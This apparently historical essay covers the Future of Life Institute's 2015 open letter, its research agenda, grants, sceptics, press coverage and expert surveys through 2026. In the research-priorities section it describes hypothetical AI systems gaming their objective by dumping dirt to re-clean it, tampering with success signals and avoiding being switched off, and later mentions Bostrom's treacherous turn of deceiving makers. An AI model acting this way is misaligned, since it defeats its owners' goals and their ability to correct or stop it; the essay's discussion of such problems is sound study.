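FLI announced the letter on 11 January 2015 (Galef, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, 2015), though FLI's current page for it is dated 28 October. Russell drafted the letter and was the first to sign it, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). The text, which FLI published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), has four paragraphs.

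Russell began by saying that for about twenty years researchers had concentrated on intelligent agents, systems that perceive and act in some environment. By "intelligence" they meant the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, which does not require a machine to be conscious or malicious. His opening paragraph ends with a list of successes such as speech recognition, self-driving cars and machine translation.

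According to the second paragraph, once a laboratory technique becomes a product, even a small improvement is worth a great deal, which attracts more investment and leads to further improvements. The paragraph describes ending disease and poverty as "not unfathomable". It also contains the letter's only note of caution, a call for research on how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

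In the third paragraph, the signatories recommend more research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", adding that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." They cite the AAAI panel as a precedent and refer to an attached document with examples. They conclude in a one-sentence paragraph that such research is important and timely and can begin today.

The open letter does not contain the words "extinction", "superintelligence", "danger", "risk" or "safety". A reader of Bostrom would still recognise the control problem in its demand that AI systems do what we want, though an engineer who had never heard of him would see ordinary good practice.

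FLI used the phrase "existential risk" about itself, although the letter left it out. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* quotes FLI's mission at the time as "to mitigate existential risks to humanity", and *January 2015 Newsletter* (Galef, 2015) gives its Twitter name as @FLIxrisk. The omission from the letter was therefore probably deliberate, because researchers had associated such language with futurists and alarmists, and FLI needed researchers to sign.

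### The research priorities, tried on a vacuum cleaner

The document attached to the letter has the same title, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's January version (2015) ran to twelve pages, and they published a revision under the same title in 2016. The short-term part covers the economy (which jobs machines will take and when), law and ethics (who is liable when a self-driving car crashes) and computer science. The long-term part concerns systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The technical research in both parts comes under four headings: verification, validity, security and control. Russell and colleagues illustrate one of these with a robot vacuum cleaner, which can also illustrate the other three.

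**Verification** asks, "Did I build the system right?" Engineers try to prove a statement of this form:

If the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ.

For the vacuum cleaner, the assumption φ might be that its sensors detect every drop in the floor, and ψ that it never falls downstairs. A proof would cover every staircase that fits the assumption, which testing could not do. Researchers had already verified a complete operating-system kernel this way. A robot that learns is harder to verify, because the known guarantees for learning systems depend on unrealistic conditions and require enormous amounts of data. In the long term, a robot might redesign its own software and would have to establish that the new version was safe. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong proof system cannot prove its own consistency. An inconsistent system could "prove" any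 action safe, so the robot has no straightforward reason to trust a successor that reasons as it does.

**Validity** is the question of whether you built the right system. The proof is worthless if φ is false, for example if the sensors misread a glossy black step. But ψ may also be the wrong requirement. If the robot's task is to clean up as much dirt as possible and it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over. Its designers should have required a clean floor. A proof can't reveal this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against. A much more capable machine might tamper with whatever signal measures its success. It would also act in so many situations that nobody could write down everything its owner cares about, so Russell and colleagues suggest that it might learn people's preferences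 by watching what they do, which is called inverse reinforcement learning.

**Security** means keeping strangers from taking over the robot through the home network. In the long term, designers may also need to protect the household from the robot itself, and the document proposes research on "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody can yet trust.

**Control** is the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" Today the owner needs a way to stop the vacuum cleaner or take over the steering. A far more capable vacuum cleaner whose only goal was clean floors would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it couldn't clean while off. Russell and colleagues call a system without this tendency "corrigible" and think research on how to build one is feasible.

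The last example describes Bostrom's instrumental convergence without his paperclip scenario, and the document cites his book. Its long-term section discusses superintelligent machines and an intelligence explosion by name, quoting both the AAAI panel's scepticism and Horvitz's later question about systems that "would threaten humanity". Anyone who read the attachment could see where the research might lead, although it does not use the terms "existential risk" or "extinction".

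To justify such work, Russell and colleagues compare it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. They also recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear power as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent sceptic can be wrong, but not how often sceptics are wrong. The insurance comparison is also imperfect, because a policy pays out whatever caused the fire, while research helps only if it makes the disaster less likely. A sceptic could accept that the probability is not negligible and still doubt that anyone in 2015 knew enough about future machines to do useful work on them. This objection doesn't apply to the short-term programme, which would have benefits, such as better vacuum cleaners, even if it did nothing to prevent a disaster.

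The published version of "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" adds a passage to the January version. It says that some people had called the agenda "anti-AI", and it "vigorously contest[s]" that description.

### What a signature meant

The number of signatures on the letter depends on the date of the count. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Cambridge centre CSER, gives over 70 on 11 January. That figure counts signatories rather than Puerto Rico attendees, and it includes Hawking, who isn't named in the conference photograph. By 18 January the total had passed 4,000, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. AI Magazine, which printed the letter at the end of the year as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), counted nearly 7,000 by press time. The Future of Life Institute reported 8,600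 for the whole of 2015, and its page for the letter now shows 11,251.

Who signed the letter mattered more than how many people signed it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed, as did Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI and had sat on the AAAI panel. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the chief executive of Nvidia.

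The best argument that the mild wording built agreement, rather than only hiding disagreement, is that people can support the same research for different reasons. LeCun did not have to believe in an intelligence explosion to want machines that follow their owners' intentions. The letter also changed what a respectable researcher could work on. Six years after members of the AAAI panel had proposed telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, the panel's chairs were asking for research that covered those outcomes, and the letter's attachment described them openly.

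The letter may have hidden disagreement among its signatories. Hardly anyone favours AI that is unreliable and harmful, so signing it revealed almost nothing about whether a person feared for humanity. Others could then read more into the list of signatories than was there. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes Musk's remark when he announced his gift: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". This is a fair paraphrase of the letter's attachment, which discusses safety, but the letter the researchers signed never used the word.

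Later events support this second view on the question of extinction. In 2023 Bengio and Russell joined Musk in signing FLI's call for a six-month pause. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Andrew Ng said that he and LeCun were both concerned about the proposal, and he called fears about human-level AI speculative. TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun has dismissed claims of existential risk. Yet LeCun and Etzioni were willing to make stronger demands when they believed in the danger, and in July 2015 both signed another FLI letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The signatories did agree in January, but about research, and signing the letter did not require them to take a position on Bostrom's conclusion.

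### Musk's ten million dollars

Musk's gift became public on 15 January, four days after the letter. FLI opened applications a week later and received nearly 300, for a total of $105 million. On 1 July FLI announced that 37 teams would share about $7 million.

Musk's money covered only $6 million of this first round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers, helped review the applications. Open Philanthropy was pleased with the result but reported that FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 stood a better chance, and that some strong proposals from leading institutions had dropped out. It suspected this was one reason the winners included so little work on deep learning, the technique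 on which most later progress in AI has depended.

The largest grant by far, 1.5 million dollars, went to Bostrom for a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said it would make his institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of machines cleverer than people. Most of the other money went to ordinary academic projects. Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, received 200,000 dollars for systems that detect situations their designers never anticipated and ask a person for help. Only two of the 37 project titles contain "superintelligence". One of those two grantees, Seth Baum, used the phrase "existential catastrophe" in his technical abstract, so applicants could evidently use such language and still win funding.

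Russell received $342,727, the most for any single research project, to study how machines can learn what people want. A year later his group at Berkeley formalised that problem in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) as a game between a human and a robot. Both are rewarded according to the human's preferences, which the robot does not know at the start. A vacuum cleaner built on this principle would treat its owner's behaviour as evidence about what to do, rather than pursue a fixed target for dirt, and the owner would have a reason to teach it. The group proved that doing the task as well as one could alone is generally not the best behaviour for the pair, because a slightly less efficient demonstration can teach the robot more. This is an advance on the validity problem, although it assumes that people have stable preferences for the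 robot to discover.

Katja Grace's project AI Impacts received 49,310 dollars to study when human-level AI might arrive. Grace (2015) wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a smaller grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Grace and another grantee, Owain Evans, later co-wrote *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a large survey of machine-learning researchers. The respondents gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years. Selman, in the summary of his own FLI project, had written of a "general consensus" that human-level AI would come within one or two decades. The survey found no such consensus, though Selman's estimate may still prove more accurate.

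Open Philanthropy reviewed the grants after eighteen months. By FLI's count, they had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops. A programme director at the US National Science Foundation had contacted Russell, partly because of the open letter, and Russell then argued for similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried that researchers might relabel work they would have done anyway as AI safety. Its doubts are more persuasive than its praise because it had helped pay for the programme, and one of the two staff members whose views it reported, Daniel Dewey, had co-written the research priorities and helped FLI run the competition.

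The letter's priorities carried over into a later research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which presents many of its directions as ways of pursuing them. Its title includes the word "existential," which the letter had avoided.

### From research to prohibition

FLI's own letters became blunter. In 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former statesmen, in a letter to world leaders that counted ungoverned AI among "existential threats". Its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". FLI lists 134,015 signatures for the statement.

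In 2015 FLI asked researchers to add something to their work, so the head of an AI laboratory could sign the letter and go back to building more capable systems, as several did. Nobody who is trying to build superintelligence could sign the 2025 statement and do the same. The later demand still depends on the kind of research FLI paid for in 2015, because scientists could hardly agree that superintelligence was controllable unless that research had succeeded. The statement leaves open who would decide that they agreed.

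The two conditions imply that FLI made the change mainly because scientists do not yet know how to build such machines safely and the public has not consented to them. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, gave a related reason in February 2026, while commenting on an ultimatum from the US Department of War. He said that people's rights and safety should not depend on what a company decides for itself, and he wanted lawmakers to set the limits, according to the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark was already uneasy about the pace in July 2015, when FLI announced its grants to increase the wisdom with which people manage the technology. He told a reporter that this wisdom was in a race with the technology's power, as Malay Mail (2015) reported.

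## Sceptical researchers and the argument over press coverage

Oren Etzioni, who had signed FLI's letter, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", as The New Yorker reported. Several prominent people who built AI systems thought Hawking and Musk were worrying about something nobody knew how to make, and some thought journalists were making matters worse.

### The case for relaxing

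Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot created the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told everyone to relax in his essay *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, November 2014). He thought people had mistaken a real advance in deep learning for progress towards minds. A program could tell whether a picture showed a cat, but it had no understanding of what a cat was and no intentions. He wrote that the Roomba had perhaps more intention than any other robot in the world. It can find its way round rearranged furniture and circle over a dirty patch until the dirt is gone, but it can't distinguish a person from any other obstacle and has no concept of a house.

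Brooks argued that a machine that set out to harm people would need intentions, a deep understanding of human beings, and hands or tools good enough to beat them, and that faster computers would not supply these. He compared this to flight, where engineers took more than a century after the first winged machines flew to land one on a branch, and managed it by working out the mathematics of stalling. He thought that with spectacular luck AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years, and that evil AI was probably centuries away.

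Bostrom feared side effects rather than malice. Two supporters of safety research shared this concern when they answered the sceptics a month later in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. But some of Brooks's requirements apply even without malice. A machine that doesn't know people exist could hurt them by accident, but it could not carry out Bostrom's treacherous turn, which requires deceiving its makers.

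Brooks's estimate of "centuries" is harder to defend, because his own conclusion about such predictions would make it a guess too. He cited a study of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, in which experts had done no better than anyone else, and concluded that "no one knows, they just guess".

Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted version of the objection in a February 2015 interview with Fusion. He said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". It might be a terrible problem in hundreds of years, he said, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. In Splinter's copy of the interview, *The case against killer robots*, he gives translation programs as evidence. They had processed nearly every text that exists in both English and Chinese,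 far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people. Ng inferred that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need new ideas. He was more worried about AI's effect on jobs.

Overpopulation on Mars would develop slowly and visibly, so the settlers could wait to act until it caused problems. Ng and Bostrom mainly disagree about whether the dangers of AI would be as easy to see coming. The Conversation quotes Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the field, who wrote in 1967 that researchers might have no practical experience of serious machine intelligence and then, "a month or so later", have a very intelligent machine. Like Ng, Solomonoff did not expect this soon, but he wanted people to think about the dangers first. Ng's claim that nobody could do productive work was already doubtful in February 2015, because Russell and colleagues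 had published a list of such work the month before.

Etzioni thought the alarmists had confused intelligence with autonomy. In a December 2014 essay, excerpted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that expecting AI to pursue its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He added that no program could pass a fourth-grade science test. The distinction between intelligence and autonomy is sound, but it doesn't remove the danger. Bostrom's paperclip machine has no purposes of its own, but its owner gives it a goal and enough autonomy to pursue it.

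Bart Selman told Popular Science that people new to the field confuse what a computer could do in principle with what it can do in practice, and that even unlimited resources "don't mean an exponential scaling up". His argument doesn't depend on whether AI would be malicious or when it might arrive. If a problem has n yes-or-no variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations, so a program that has to check them all takes twice as long for every variable added. A computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables in the same time. A machine improving itself would run into the limit that Bengio suspected. The argument is decisive against brute force but less decisive against a machine that finds a better method, as a clever machine would presumably try to do.

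### "Rein in" and "protect mankind"

In January 2015 the sceptics also began to criticise the reporting of FLI's letter. The BBC's headline, *Experts pledge to rein in AI research*, was wrong, because the signatories had recommended more research and the letter did not ask anyone to slow down. Statt (2015) opened his CNET article, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind", though he put it decades away and went on to quote the letter accurately. His headline misdescribes the letter but is fairly close to the motives of some of the people behind it, since FLI existed to reduce existential risks.

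Other outlets covered the letter better. The news agency AFP's report appeared as *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015). Gizmodo reported in *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* that the signatories were not calling for a ban. CIO quoted the research priorities at length in *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, including the mention of a verified operating-system kernel.

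Erik Sofge angrily criticised the coverage in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He called the BBC's headline a falsehood and told readers that many journalists "are lying to you". He complained that reporters had interviewed none of the people behind the Future of Life Institute's letter and had instead used old quotations from Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers.

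Selman told Sofge that the letter was meant to calm the hysteria in the press and draw attention to nearer problems, such as a mortgage company's software breaking privacy law by accident. He said an AI takeover was "not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. In FLI's own newsletter, however, Galef listed the BBC, CNET and Popular Science among the outlets that had featured the letter, without distinguishing between them.

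After Musk announced his $10 million donation, Sofge added a correction saying that he had underplayed FLI's interest in acting on superintelligence, or perhaps underestimated how panicked Musk was. In the announcement, Musk spoke of scenarios in which "recovery of human civilization does not occur". This is close to Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, though Musk didn't use the term in the remarks Sofge quoted.

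Sofge was right about the BBC's headline but relied too much on Selman's "us", which did not include Russell, who drafted the letter. Sofge also called the worried researchers an extreme minority. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, listed some of them in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* on Slate Star Codex, including David McAllester, who thought machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves. A list like this can show that the worried researchers were eminent, but not that there were many of them.

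Alexander had made the opposite complaint about the press in August 2014. In *If The Media Reported On Other Dangers Like It Does AI Risk*, on Slate Star Codex, he imagined a report on a nuclear war that could destroy civilisation and might also "cause thousands of people to be put out of work". In another parody, experts conclude that Russia will not invade Ukraine because one battalion it might drop at night cannot parachute at night. Alexander admitted that the media had done much better than he expected.

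The BBC's story would have annoyed both men. Its headline presented a request for research as a restraint on it. But the story described the long-term danger as a possible breakdown in a system running infrastructure, while the research priorities describe something worse, a machine that works very well and resists being switched off.

### Thirty years of The New York Times

Sofge and Alexander each argued from a few articles, whereas *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) was a quantitative study. Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz, who had set up the AAAI panel, gathered more than 3 million articles that The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and paid three online workers to rate each paragraph. The raters judged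 whether it was really about AI, how optimistic it was on a five-point scale, and which hopes and fears from a list it contained.

The newspaper's optimistic articles about AI outnumbered its pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds increased in number after 2009. But the share of its AI articles that mentioned a loss of control more than tripled compared with the 1980s.

The evidence for that increase is weak. Over thirty years the raters found only 231 mentions of loss of control, an average of fewer than eight a year. A paragraph counted if a single rater voted for it. When Fast and Horvitz tested this rule on another fear, the military use of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it selected were mistakes. Requiring two votes removed the mistakes but missed 41 per cent of the genuine cases. The raters also recorded only whether a fear was present, so a paragraph in which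 a sceptic dismissed it might have counted.

The study also cannot show what Hawking and Musk contributed, because the rise in AI coverage began in late 2009, after a front-page story about the AAAI panel, whose members had wanted to reassure the public. Fast and Horvitz checked their result outside the newspaper by training a program on the ratings and running it on Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015. The program found a similar rise, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one newspaper, though the program learned from the same imperfect ratings.

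### What the experts thought

Each side also claimed that experts agreed with it. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 that Bostrom had used in his book. Etzioni ran a rival survey in 2016 (summarised in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*) and published it in MIT Technology Review, with the headline claim that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

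| | Müller and Bostrom | Etzioni |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | 549, in four groups | 193 fellows of AAAI |
| Replies | 170 (31%) | 80 (41%) |
| Question about timing | By what year is there a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person? | When will we achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it? |
| Answers | Medians: 2022, 2040 and 2075 | Within 10 years: 0%; in 10–25 years: 7.5%; in more than 25 years: 67.5%; never: 25% |
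| Question about harm | How likely is each of five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad? | None |
| Answers | Mean probabilities: "on balance bad" 13%, "extremely bad" 18% | None |

Müller and Bostrom's overall figures depend heavily on whom they asked. Of the 170 people who replied, 115 had attended conferences that the two had organised or hosted. The 72 of them from meetings on human-level AI put the chance of the worst outcome at 24 per cent, while the 29 who replied from among the hundred most-cited AI researchers put it at 8 per cent. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a veteran critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics had declined to take part.

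They had avoided terms such as "singularity" to keep the survey from being associated with any camp. Yet they labelled the worst answer "existential catastrophe", a term from Bostrom's own work.

Etzioni treated the answer "more than 25 years" as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so he counted respondents who chose it as unworried. Stuart Russell, who had chosen it, and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. They pointed out that his results would equally support the headline that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, and added that by his logic people should ignore climate change. Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

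Dafoe and Russell have the stronger argument here, but their own figure needs careful reading. They wrote that more than half of the most-cited respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. In a group of 29, that could be as few as fifteen people, and "on balance bad" can mean something much less severe than extinction. Russell's language had also changed since January 2015, when he drafted a letter without the word "risk". In this reply, less than two years later, he wrote that many prominent experts recognised AI as a possible existential risk.

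Later surveys had better samples. Grace and colleagues got 352 replies from 1,634 researchers, and Alexander noted on Slate Star Codex that they had not oversampled futurist conferences. In a later poll by AI Impacts, half of the respondents put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5 per cent or more. Tom Dietterich, one of FLI's first grantees, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking the question this way promotes the idea. His objection is fair and also applies to Müller and Bostrom's survey, but Etzioni's survey shows that leaving the question out is no better.

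### Great programmers, great mathematicians

Selman told Sofge in 2015 that machines would probably match people at some tasks, such as recognising speech, within ten or twenty years. He said it was much less clear whether they would be "great programmers, or great mathematicians", and that the barriers might be fundamental.

By the end of 2026, AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) presented its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) described how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven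 days, a task that required both programming and mathematics.

AI also weakened an assumption behind the scaling argument. Computer scientists had long supposed that 3-SAT, a standard puzzle with yes-or-no variables, takes exponential time to solve. In October an OpenAI system refuted this, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Such puzzles may still be hard, but less hard than almost everyone believed in 2015.

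Selman had expressed doubt rather than made a prediction, and his main point has held up better than his examples. More resources have not set off a sudden explosion. Progress has been fast but very expensive. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (Fortune, November 2026) put the company's future spending commitments at about 895 billion dollars, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

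Etzioni's school test looks dated. Epoch AI reported in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that by January 2025 a model could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test, at about thirty cents a question. Forecasts have also shortened from the centuries that Ng and Brooks suggested. Even Ege Erdil, who expects a longer wait than many of his colleagues, gave 2040 as his median date for full automation in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate published by Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026). Brooks's view of physical machines has held up better. Robohub noted that in November 2026 the One Hundred Year Study still listed AI that acts in the physical world among the field's open grand challenges.

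### When the warnings came from inside

The largest wave of extinction warnings so far began in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A colleague, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this was "not unreasonable". Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slowdown. Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, reported for NPR that fears of extinction were surging.

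The American public was already uneasy. In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, November 2026). AP-NORC found that 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, October 2026). In a 2015 poll cited by Fast and Horvitz, one person in three believed that AI threatened humanity. The questions differ too much to measure how opinion changed, and Dietterich's objection about wording also applies to the Quinnipiac question.

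Critics now had a different complaint, that talk of existential risk served the AI industry. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) argued that such talk was "highly convenient" for executives facing opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms. She wrote that it did not matter whether they believed it. Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, in Prospect, argued that the industry itself had imposed the story. He wrote that companies cultivate the myth of geniuses whose inventions are beyond everyone else, and that the danger of those inventions flatters the geniuses.

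In 2015 Sofge wanted reporters to stop quoting celebrities and ask the people who built AI. In 2026 Ball complained that reporters assumed the builders knew best. The older objection was mostly about facts, above all how far away such machines were, and technical progress has since counted against it. The newer one is about motives and attention, so no mathematical proof or benchmark will refute it. It is also little help in judging whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a warning that is true, and such a warning can still distract people from other harms.

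The idea of a distraction was not entirely new. Ng had worried more about jobs in 2015, and two years later he said that hype about evil AI was helping to "whitewash" job losses (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2017). But Ng, who built AI himself, was criticising alarmists outside the field, whereas Lennard and Ball accuse the people who build it.

The charge of self-interest fits some of those who gave warnings better than others. Executives may gain from sounding powerful, though Lennard herself noted that AI shares had fallen during the alarm. It is harder to see what Coxon gained by resigning, or Hinton by leaving Google in 2023 to speak more freely. If the warnings were a distraction from data centres, they were not a very effective one. On 3 November, less than two months after the alarm began, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on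 them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026).
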